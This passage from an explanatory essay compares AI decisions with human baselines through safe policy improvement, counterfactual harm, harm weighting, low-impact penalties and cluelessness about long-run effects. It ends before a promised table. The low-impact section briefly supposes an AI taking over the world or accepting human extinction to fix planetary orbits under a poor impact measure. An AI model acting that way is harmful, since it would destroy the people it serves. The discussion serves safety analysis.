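*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies this to policies that can abstain from a decision. The baseline policy decides whenever the new one abstains, and the algorithm adopts the combined policy only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement passes the test. In more than 2,000 trials on synthetic data, the algorithm returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

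In October 2026, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* applied the same idea to language models. Best-of-N sampling means generating N answers and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest, much as Byrnes's AI picks the best of five samples. A larger N gives the scoring model more influence, but also more chances to choose an answer that it wrongly rates highly. The baseline is N = 1, the same language model without selection.

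The method calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement for every candidate N at once. Suppose the estimated improvement is 0.06 for N = 4, with a lower bound of 0.02, and 0.09 for N = 16, with a lower bound of −0.01. The method picks N = 4, although N = 16 has the higher estimate. If no candidate has a positive lower bound, it stays with N = 1. The "no-harm guarantee" is asymptotic (it holds in the limit of unlimited data), so it doesn't put an exact limit on the risk for a particular sample.

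*Deep SPI* (2025) instead limits how far each update can move from the current policy. If an update can change an action's probability by at most a quarter, a probability of 10% ends up between 7.5% and 12.5%. With finitely many states and actions, and a starting policy that gives every action some chance, the paper proves that a suitable series of updates keeps improving the policy. But each improvement is measured against the AI's previous version, so a hospital's AI could get better with every update and still do worse than its doctors did without it.

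### The price of staying close

These methods require detailed information about the baseline. Laroche and colleagues assume access to the old policy itself, and some earlier methods require knowing how well it performs. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* notes that designers can also estimate the policy from the records. This works less well if the records leave out what people based their decisions on. If doctors gave drug C only to patients who looked frail, and nobody wrote that down, an algorithm that copies the 2% will give it to the wrong people.

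A guarantee based on last year's records compares the AI with last year's doctors, even if the hospital would have better doctors by now. Matching a poor policy also still gives poor results. An average can improve while some people do worse, so *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a rate of harm relative to a reference policy.

Staying close to the baseline limits the gains most where the baseline is worst. A quantilizer never chooses an action that has zero probability under its base distribution, and Laroche and colleagues' main algorithm never prescribes a drug that the doctors have never prescribed. Even if that drug would save most of the patients, the AI won't prescribe it until someone else tries it.

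## Telling harm apart from a smaller benefit

Two AIs can beat the same baseline by the same amount even though only one of them harms anyone. Suppose one medical AI saves 30 patients in every hundred and kills nobody, while another saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived without it. Both save a net 30 lives per hundred patients. A firm that gives its engineers a coding assistant can measure the effect on senior and junior engineers separately. A hospital often can't separate the patients who are harmed from the others, because when someone dies after treatment, nobody sees what would have happened without it.

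### Splitting the net difference

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a way to count the losses separately. They start from the account of harm that Carlson discusses, on which an act harms someone who would have been better off without it. In place of "without it" they put a *default action*, written ā. This is often doing nothing, but it can also be a placebo or whatever the clinical guidelines recommend. For a person in circumstances x who receives action a and ends up with outcome y, the *counterfactual harm* is

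$$h = E\big[\max(U_{\bar a} - U_a,\; 0) \,\big|\, a, x, y\big].$$

$U_a$ is the utility the person actually got, and $U_{\bar a}$ is the utility they would have got under the default action. For each possible result of the default action, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would have been no better off. It then averages these amounts, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened to the person. *Counterfactual benefit*, b, is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

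Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm and benefit of an action before anyone takes it. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$E[U \mid a,x] - E[U \mid \bar a,x] = E[b \mid a,x] - E[h \mid a,x].$$

Benefit minus harm equals the outcome someone gets minus the outcome they would have got otherwise. For example, if someone gets 7 and would have got 10, the benefit is 0 and the harm is 3, and 0 − 3 = 7 − 10. This holds for any pair of outcomes, so it also holds for the average.

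The left side is the net difference, with the default action as the baseline and the person's utility as V. A net difference of 30 therefore fixes only the gap between benefit and harm, which could be 30 and 0 or 1,030 and 1,000. (Kosoy's Hippocratic principle also stops gains from cancelling losses, but across hypotheses about the world and not across people.)

The paper's main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues assume that whether a patient responds to treatment 1, or is allergic to treatment 2, is independent of whether they would have survived untreated.

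| Patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would have died, but the treatment saves them | 50% × 60% = 30% | 50% × 80% = 40% |
| Would have lived, but the treatment kills them | 0% | 50% × 20% = 10% |
| Live either way | 50% | 40% |
| Die either way | 20% | 10% |
| Survive in total | 80% | 80% |

Both treatments have a net difference of 30 percentage points compared with no treatment, but only treatment 2 harms anyone.

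### Agents that avoid causing harm

An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues therefore have the agent maximise U − λh, which subtracts an extra penalty for harm. By their theorem, this amounts to counting each unit of benefit once and each unit of harm 1 + λ times. If λ is 3, treatment 2 scores 40 − 4 × 10 = 0, the same as leaving patients untreated, while treatment 1 still scores 30.

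Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects an average return of 100 dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds 10 dollars for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the 80 dollars. An agent that penalises variance never makes the clever trade. It multiplies the investment if the penalty is light and cancels the investment if the penalty is heavier, because its objective penalises ordinary market swings that Alice would have faced anyway. If the default action is to leave the investment alone, the clever trade harms nobody, and an agent that penalises harm chooses it once λ is above about 12.

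Richens and colleagues also tried the method on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The default action was a dose of zero. Symptoms improved most on average at 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ = 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Doses somewhat below 19.3 mg could cut expected harm by half while reducing the average improvement by 0.2%, or cut it by 90% while reducing the improvement by 2%.

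The harm in this model is tiny even before the 90% cut. Under the paper's own formula and parameters, a dose of 19.3 mg produces an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Cutting the harm by 90% gives up about 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm, which is worthwhile only if λ is above roughly 45. The experiment shows that the best dose can depend on how much harm matters, but not that doctors who ignore harm are hurting many patients.

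### What a trial can't reveal

The 10% figure for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that allergies are equally common among patients who would have survived untreated and those who wouldn't. If only patients who were going to die anyway are allergic, the treatment harms nobody. If only patients who were going to live are allergic, it harms 20%. All three possibilities fit a trial in which 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive:

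| Harmed | Saved | Live either way | Die either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The harmed share can't be above 20%, because only 20% of treated patients die. A larger trial would measure the 50% and the 80% more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Researchers can sometimes narrow it with other data, such as outcomes for patients who choose their own treatment, or by assuming that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

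When the true figure is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit. This ensures that an agent never accepts more harm than intended. But treatments 1 and 2 have the same survival rate, so the limit is 20% for both, and the agent again can't distinguish them.

The same problem lies behind the paper's most ambitious theorem, which concerns *factual* objectives. These score an agent only on its circumstances, its action and the outcome, as ordinary machine learning does. Richens and colleagues prove that for any such objective, under mild conditions, some change in the environment would make the agent cause needless harm, meaning that another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The proof constructs two environments in which every action produces the same statistics, but action A harms more people than action B in one and fewer in the other.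 A factual objective ranks A and B the same way in both environments, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Richens and colleagues conclude that safe agents need to reason about counterfactuals. That seems right if the aim is to avoid this kind of harm, but such reasoning isn't enough. The two environments would produce identical trial results, so even an agent with a perfect definition of harm would need some other source of information to know which one it was in.

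### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a *default utility*, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if

1. the person ends up below the default utility, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

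The second condition can be tested against any available alternative. Beckers and colleagues also use a broader notion of cause than "it wouldn't have happened otherwise". To test whether an action caused an outcome, they imagine the alternative action while keeping some of the other facts as they actually were.

Beckers and colleagues hold some facts fixed to handle cases of *preemption*, in which one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so comparing only the two outcomes shows no harm. They therefore hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. Batman then lives if he has no heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. In their military version, a drone bombs a refugee camp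 by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees end up about as badly off as they would have been without the drone's attack, but it would be absurd to say that the drone didn't harm them.

Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict using a different method. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. They compute harm only along chosen causal paths, leaving out the path through which Alice's theft prevents Eve's.

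A simple comparison can also have the opposite problem, because it counts failing to benefit someone as harm even where there seems to be none. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at having no clubs, so Robin isn't below it. Richens and colleagues treat not giving the clubs as the default action, and an action can't be harmful compared with itself. Both accounts can still count withholding a benefit as harm when someone has a claim to it. Richens and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who withholds clubs that Bob has already paid for. Beckers and colleagues consider a diner who leaves no tip, which harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

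In all these cases the verdict depends on what people are entitled to, which neither definition specifies. Beckers and colleagues describe an AI that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall but misses a tumour that a human would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family wants to compare the death with what a human reader would have achieved. The hospital replies that using the AI was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. The definitions clarify this disagreement but don't settle which comparison is right.

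### The objections on each side

Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, someone who takes the default action can do no harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. The doctor has plainly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default action, the harm under this definition is zero. Beckers and colleagues also object that Richens and colleagues give no rule for choosing which causal paths to include, so a modeller can pick whichever paths give the desired answer.

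Richens and colleagues answer that the default action is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do. Someone who wants to know whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug, whatever the guidelines recommend. This deals with the case of the allergic patient, but the complaint about paths is harder to answer. In one of their cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The two causal models are identical, yet Richens and colleagues find harm in the theft and none in the shooting, because they leave out a path in one case and keep it in the other. They defend this by saying that direct harm and overall harm are different and that people ask about both.

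Their own objection is that Beckers and colleagues count too many choices as harmful. Suppose a soldier is drowning, and an officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots the soldier because the officer doesn't. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so Beckers and colleagues would say the officer harmed the soldier.

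The two treatments are a more practical example. Beckers and colleagues' definition allows comparison with any available action, so patients who die after treatment 1 count as harmed if treatment 2 would have saved them. In the model above, 20% of patients die after treatment 1, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, which is 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and treatment 1 would have saved 80% of them, which is also 16%. By this definition the two treatments are equally harmful, although treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

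Richens and colleagues' definition is better suited to deciding whether to run an AI. If not running the AI is the default action, benefit minus harm equals the net difference between running it and not running it. Measuring harm against a default utility gives no such equation. Beckers and colleagues' definition is more useful after an accident, when people dispute who caused it and whether there was a better option. They imagine a self-driving car that detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. It assumes that its own driver needs 10 seconds to react, so it steers into the safety fence. The driver is hurt, though less badly than in a collision. If the only alternative was to do nothing, they call this harm but not *strict* harm, because the alternative would have been worse. If the car could have alerted the driver, and the driver is right that they could have swerved in time, it is strict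 harm.

### Whether harm should count extra

We can count harm separately without giving it extra weight. The weight of harm, w, is the number of lives saved needed to make up for one life lost, which is 1 + λ in Richens and colleagues' notation. Several statisticians and economists have argued that w should be above 1, often citing the maxim "first, do no harm".

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) tested the idea in *Russian roulette* on a player who has to fire a gun with one bullet in six chambers but may switch to a gun with one bullet in seven. Out of 42 equally likely combinations of spins, the player survives with both guns in 30 and dies with both in 1. Switching saves the player in 6 and kills the player in 5. If each death caused by switching counts twice (w = 2), the score for switching is 6 − 2 × 5 = −4. By this score, the player should keep the more dangerous gun, which is ridiculous.

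Gelman and Mikhaeil propose averaging over pure chance for each person before looking for harm. The player's chance of survival then rises from 5/6 with the first gun to 6/7 with the second, and nobody is worse off. They would allow extra weight for harm in a case where the numbers are the same but the variation comes from differences between people. In their example, one snakebite antidote fails in the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the seventh with a different condition. Switching to the second antidote would mean that some people die whom the first would have saved. Even so, a patient who didn't know their own genes would have the same reason to want the second antidote as the player has to want the second gun.

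Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend giving harm extra weight against the charge of incoherence. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory if an "outcome" includes what would have happened under the other options. They also apply the roulette numbers to a judge's choice between releasing defendants and imposing cash bail, where 5/6 of defendants avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 do under bail. If each defendant's outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and leads to the rearrest of another 12%, who would have avoided it if released. A judge who puts more weight on the harm the state causes might reasonably choose release.

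The proof answers the charge of incoherence, but the bail example is less convincing. Detention burdens everyone in jail, including those who would have behaved the same either way. That is a good reason to favour release, but an ordinary penalty term for imposing bail would account for it without any counterfactuals.

One of the three, Tomasz Strzalecki, argues separately in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias* (first released in March 2026 as *Hippocratic Utility*) that extra weight on harm applies to far fewer decisions than people assume. Suppose an old drug saves 10% of patients and a new one saves 20%. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the new drug saves 18% who would have died on the old one and loses 8% who would have lived. If each of those losses counts three times as much as a life saved (w = 3), the score for switching is 18 − 24 = −6, so doctors should stay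 with a drug that saves half as many people. If chemists had discovered the drugs in the opposite order, the same doctors would prescribe the better drug only because it came first.

Strzalecki thinks extra weight may be justified when the alternative is no treatment, but doubts that "no treatment" is a clear category. If the doctor prescribes nothing, the patient may buy the old drug at a pharmacy, in which case the choice is again between two drugs.

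In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found a related problem with three options for tuberculosis. They ranked the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Results |
| --- | --- |
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

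At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches treatments when the switch helps at least as many patients as it harms could go from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to nothing.

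Koch and colleagues reply that there is no contradiction, because taking strong antibiotics instead of nothing isn't the same choice as taking them instead of weak ones. But the doctor still has to prescribe something. Using the sizes of the gains and losses, as Richens and colleagues do, removes the circular ranking, but Strzalecki's complaint then applies again. All three options average 3.5, so every switch brings equal benefit and harm on average, and with any w above 1 the doctor sticks with whatever the patient is already taking. Measuring all three options against one fixed default gives a consistent ranking but requires justifying that default.

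The maxim "first, do no harm" gives little support to either side. *The Application Matters*, a blog post by Gelman's co-author, points out that the phrase isn't in the Hippocratic Oath. A text from the same tradition tells doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm". The post interprets this as a commitment to each patient, not a formula for choosing treatments. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) notes that modern medical ethics may equate avoiding harm with providing a due standard of care. A doctor can meet that standard even when a patient would have done better untreated.

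### An AI that helps many people and hurts a few

Suppose 900 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would survive if doctors chose their treatment, and 920 would survive if an AI did. Suppose also that the AI would save 30 patients the doctors would lose, and lose 10 the doctors would save.

Someone who looks only at the net difference would run the AI because 20 more people live, while someone who gives harm extra weight would run it only if w is below 3. At w = 4, the score is 30 − 40 = −10, so the hospital keeps its doctors, and 20 more patients in every thousand die. A hospital that had started with the AI would keep it, even at w = 1. Strzalecki's argument applies directly here because the alternative to the AI is another way of choosing treatments rather than no treatment.

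Gelman and Mikhaeil think it matters why the AI loses those 10 patients. If its mistakes fall at random, it lowers everyone's risk from 10% to 8%, and the hospital owes nobody an apology for switching. If it reliably fails people with a particular rare condition, the decision makes them worse off, and it is at least arguable that the harm to them should get extra weight. Beckers and colleagues' definition would help the families of the 10 state their complaint, but a valid complaint doesn't mean that the hospital should have left the AI off.

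In practice the hospital wouldn't know that the AI harmed 10 patients. Survival rates of 90% and 92% are compatible with any number of harmed patients from 0 to 80. With w = 2, the AI is worth running if it harms fewer than 20, so even a trial that measured both rates perfectly wouldn't show whether to run it. A hospital that assumed the worst would count 100 saved and 80 harmed, for a score of 100 − 160 = −60, and might reject an AI that harms nobody.

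A better approach would be to look for the patients the AI fails. If staff can recognise all 10 in advance and leave them to the doctors, 930 patients survive, nobody is worse off than before, and the value of w no longer matters.

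## Unforeseeable consequences and people who exist in only one of the worlds

The patients the AI saves in the last example go home, drive to work, vote and have children, none of which they would have done without it. The hospital stops counting once its patients have lived or died, but the net difference includes these later effects for as long as they last. Nobody can foresee most of them, and within a few generations they change who exists.

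### A breakfast that swings an election

Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for anyone who wants to define a low-impact AI. If an AI is started, particles end up in different places than they would have otherwise, and the two worlds differ more as time passes. Most of the differences are trivial, such as the atoms that make up the US president being slightly to the left of where they would have been. But some processes, such as the weather, are chaotic, so a tiny change at the start can lead to a huge one later.

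In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter. Partly because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast has a large effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call it a high-impact action, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. They therefore count only changes that someone could have predicted. The breakfast had a predictable impact if the AI knew that apricots would raise Alice's chance of winning to 70%, but not if it gave her a 50% chance whatever the voter ate.

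### Sorting worlds into cells

To predict anything useful, we have to ignore most of the detail. *Coarse-graining* means treating worlds as equivalent if they match on certain chosen features. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest features as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. Worlds that agree on every feature belong to the same *cell*. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

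$$R = \max_{c}\,\big|P(c \mid X) - P(c \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Here c is a cell, X means that the AI starts and ¬X that it doesn't. Suppose the only feature is a country's rice harvest:

| Harvest | Probability without the AI | Probability with the AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Normal | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Good | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The largest change is 0.2, so R = 0.2.

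Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of features. Few people care about a feature such as how fast Io rotates, but an AI that took over the world would find it hard to leave all of the features undisturbed. The designers have to leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its electricity consumption. They can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to notice.

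Taking the maximum works badly when there are very many cells. It detects an AI that forces the world into one particular cell, but it can miss changes spread over many cells. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to land in any of a million cells, and with it in any of a million different ones. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, even though the two sets of cells don't overlap. Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, instead measures a *probability shift* by adding up the sizes of all the changes and dividing by two. That gives 0.2 for the rice harvest and 1, the highest possible value, for the million cells. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of their maximum could work too.

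### The size of a change and its value

Neither measure tells us whether the AI does any good. If we swap the two probability columns in the table, the AI makes poor harvests more likely and good ones less likely, but R is still 0.2. To get the net difference, we have to give each cell a value v(c) and keep the signs of the changes:

$$\Delta = \sum_{c} v(c)\,\big(P_{\text{on}}(c) - P_{\text{off}}(c)\big)$$

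If a poor harvest is worth −20, a normal one 0 and a good one 5, the AI in the table has a net difference of 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. Swapping the columns gives −3. The formula also assumes that the average value of the worlds within a cell is the same with and without the AI. An AI that improved harvests by forcing people to work on farms would violate this assumption, because the cells record only the rice harvest.

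Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals measures how hard an AI's influence would be to detect later. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. This measure has the same limitation, since a forgotten thief and a forgotten benefactor would get the same score.

Even the size of a change depends on what people care about. Naiff and Goel (2023) illustrate this in *Low-impact agency* with an example from Armstrong's later work, which they call the orbit imbalance problem. An AI calculates that its actions have shifted the Earth very slightly, so that in a billion years the planets will follow noticeably different orbits. If the size of a change is measured by how much mass ends up somewhere else, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. An AI that used this measure might accept human extinction if that let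 it correct the orbits.

Naiff and Goel conclude that designers have to specify which features matter to people, but they expect this to be easier than specifying what is good. They point out that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact action. That sort of agreement may be enough for penalizing impact, but it isn't enough for judging whether an action makes the world better or worse on net, because one of them would have counted the invasion as good and the other as bad.

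### The argument that nobody can know the sign

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea whether the total consequences of what they do are good or bad. Shiller quotes Lenman's main example, in which a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so if only consequences count, perhaps Richard should have killed her.

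The example is extreme, but the mechanism is common. Changing one person's parents or genes changes all of that person's descendants and the children of anyone whose life those descendants affect. As Shiller explains the argument, each change causes, on average, at least two changes in the next generation. An act that looks kind is then about as likely as not to turn out terribly in the long run.

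Lenman was attacking consequentialism, and a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare spells out the conclusion. Starting the Holocaust also changed who was born later, so a consequentialist would have to admit that it is very nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. Since that is absurd, the argument goes, consequentialism must be false.

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) accepts the claim about actual consequences and rejects two easy replies to it. The first is that effects die away like ripples on a pond. Her counterexample is stopping to help an old lady across the road. Both women then reach every later point on their way home at a different time, and they slightly delay or speed up other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child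 does is then a consequence of helping the old lady. A popular navigation app must change the timing of millions of journeys a day in the same way.

The good and bad effects only partly cancel out, and the remainder tends to grow as the number of effects increases. If someone adds up 10,000 effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total will be about 80 away from zero on average. With a million effects, it will be about 800 away.

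### Effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves answers by comparing expected consequences instead of actual ones. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking past her might too, and for every way that helping could lead to one, there is an equally plausible way that walking past could. If the chance is one in a billion either way, and the dictator would be worth −1,000,000, each option has an expected loss of 0.001 and the difference is zero. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and considers it harmless. It doesn't change the expected net difference an AI makes, even though the worlds with and without the AI will eventually have completely different histories.

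This reasoning depends on a *principle of indifference*, by which we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it can give contradictory answers. Suppose we know only that a book's cover has a single colour. The chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are "red", "blue", "green" and so on. Greaves replies that this only rules out applying the principle everywhere. It still seems to give the right answer for a coin we know nothing about, and Greaves thinks the paired stories about the dictator are just as clear a case.

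In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) points out that the probabilities are not exactly equal. Someone who helps the old lady is more likely to be her friend five years later, or to have fallen in love with her son. Friederich's version of simple cluelessness therefore requires only that we have no reason to expect the unforeseeable consequences of one option to be substantially better than those of the other. This condition is easier to satisfy than exact equality, and it fits most small decisions about software.

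### Effects where the evidence points both ways

Greaves's concern is *complex cluelessness*. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be much better than the other's, other reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out bed nets. The usual estimate of its value counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money for health care may also make governments less likely to provide it themselves. These effects could be larger than the direct benefit. The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation are not symmetric,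 so nothing justifies assigning 50% to each side.

An AI that speeds up scientific research puts people in a similar position. Suppose that the research it helps with over the next few years is worth 2. In the long run, faster research may make the world richer and healthier, which would be worth 25, or it may produce new weapons before anyone knows how to control them, which would be worth −25. With p for the probability of the good result,

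$$\Delta = 2 + 25p - 25(1-p) = 50p - 23.$$

Suppose well-informed people who have considered all the evidence could reasonably put p anywhere from 36% to 62%. The net difference then ranges from −5 to +8. Greaves models this with *imprecise credences*, which represent a person's beliefs as a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use the same model and call one option better than another only if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set and higher under at least one. Running the AI is better if p is 62% and worse if p is 36%, so by this definition the AI is neither net beneficial nor net detrimental.

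A range of −5 to +8 is different from a net difference of zero. If running the AI and not running it were exactly equal in value, any small improvement to the AI would make running it better. Here, an improvement worth 1 only moves the range to between −4 and +9, which still includes both signs. An improvement worth 6 would make running the AI better, because the range would then be +1 to +14.

The worlds with and without the AI should be compared under each probability, because looking at each world's range of values separately can mislead. Suppose an asteroid may hit the Earth whatever the AI does. If it is unlikely to hit, the world is worth 10 with the AI and 7 without it. If it is likely to hit, the world is worth −50 with the AI and −53 without it. The ranges, −50 to 10 and −53 to 7, overlap almost entirely, but the AI makes the world better by 3 in both cases, so it is net beneficial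 even if no one knows how likely the asteroid is to hit.

Greaves considers three rules for acting on a range like −5 to +8. A liberal rule permits both running the AI and leaving it off, because neither is worse under every probability assignment. A restrictive rule permits neither, because each is worse under some assignment. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either is permitted, and Greaves thinks this best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) finds the liberal rule plausible and argues that it conflicts with many of the rankings of good causes proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources.

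### What it takes to get a verdict back

The simplest reply is to choose a number. Many Bayesians hold that a rational person always has a precise probability, even if the evidence doesn't dictate which. Someone who settles on 50% gets a net difference of 2, and someone who settles on 40% gets −3. Neither can give the other a reason to change their mind, and a developer who wants to run the AI can easily settle on 50%.

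Shiller denies that most acts make much difference to the distant future. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't affect which card someone draws after a fair shuffle. If many events are genuinely random, they act like the shuffle, and someone much like Hitler may have been about as likely to appear whatever Richard did to Angie. The argument requires chance to be part of the fundamental laws of nature, which physicists and philosophers still dispute. It also applies only to routine acts, whose effects on the distant future have no consistent direction. Running an AI that makes all research faster may be more like adding four extra aces to the deck, which changes the odds however well someone shuffles it.

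Friederich sorts effects by how much they depend on circumstances. Flicking a switch turns on a lamp in almost any circumstances, so the causation is *insensitive*. Helping the old lady leads to the birth of a particular child only if countless other details are exactly right, so that causation is *sensitive*. It would be arbitrary to call the help "the" cause of the birth. Friederich argues that people trying to do good in the near term can treat these two kinds of unforeseen effect separately, and that this makes Greaves's worry much less serious for them. They still have to investigate side effects that would occur in most circumstances, such as the research AI's contribution to weapons. Friederich is more pessimistic about attempts to shape the distant future, because their results are inherently hard to predict and they often backfire. This counts against running an AI mainly for the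 good it might do in a thousand years.

Kollin and colleagues propose a different approach, *bracketing*, which leaves out the consequences we are clueless about. Discounting the distant future wouldn't achieve this, they note, because people can be more clueless about some near effects than about some distant ones. In their example, a donor can fund bed nets, which are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die, or grant a wish, which is worth 1 to a child who is ill. The value for future generations is −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish and somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor buys nets. The total expected value is then 6 for the wish and somewhere between −60 and 15 for the nets. If the donor leaves out the effects on future generations, the nets are better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for the wish.

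In *bottom-up* bracketing, we set aside each person for whom the comparison is indeterminate and add up the results for everyone else. Kollin and colleagues show that this can recommend an option that is certain to be worse in total. Here is their example, applied to an AI that affects three people:

| | If a certain event happens | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI runs | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cem 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cem 10 |
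| AI stays off | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cem 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cem 0 |

Nobody knows anything about how likely the event is. Ben and Cem might each do better or worse with the AI, so under bottom-up bracketing we ignore them and run the AI for Ann's sake. But the total is 11 with the AI and 20 without it, whether or not the event happens.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer *top-down* bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison has a definite answer. Here that group is all three people, so the AI stays off. This method can produce circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They address this with more complicated rules for choosing among several options or over time.

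In 2026, *Announcing*, the call for entries to an essay competition, summarised Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that evidence about the future is too poor to support any verdict on which actions better serve the impartial good. The competition led to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August. One entry, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that altruism should be centred on persons. This would make sense of helping Ann if there were no other way to take Ben and Cem into account. But we know that together they get 20 without the AI and only 10 with it, and it is hard to see why someone who cares about people should ignore that.

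*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks the theory Lenman attacked has a worse problem, because it presupposes that there is a fact about exactly what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If chance is real, there may be no such fact about the world without the AI. The net difference partly avoids this problem because it needs only probabilities for what would have happened.

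Greaves also observes that choosing a job, having children and going to war all meet the three conditions for complex cluelessness, yet most people manage to make such decisions without being paralysed. If the net difference is indeterminate, this comparison can't settle whether to run an AI, but other considerations might, such as whether people could reverse the decision. The indeterminacy is not itself a reason to leave the AI off. More evidence can also help. In the research example, the AI breaks even when p is 46%. If a careful study of how research leads to weapons ruled out everything below 50%, the range would shrink to between 2 and 8, and the AI would be net beneficial even though p was still uncertain.

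### Better for whom

So far V has been a single number for the whole world. Economists often want to compare two situations without adding up gains and losses across people, and the *Pareto test* is the standard way to do so. An AI passes if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

Suppose a city lets an AI translate its official documents. The table shows the effects in thousands of dollars a year:

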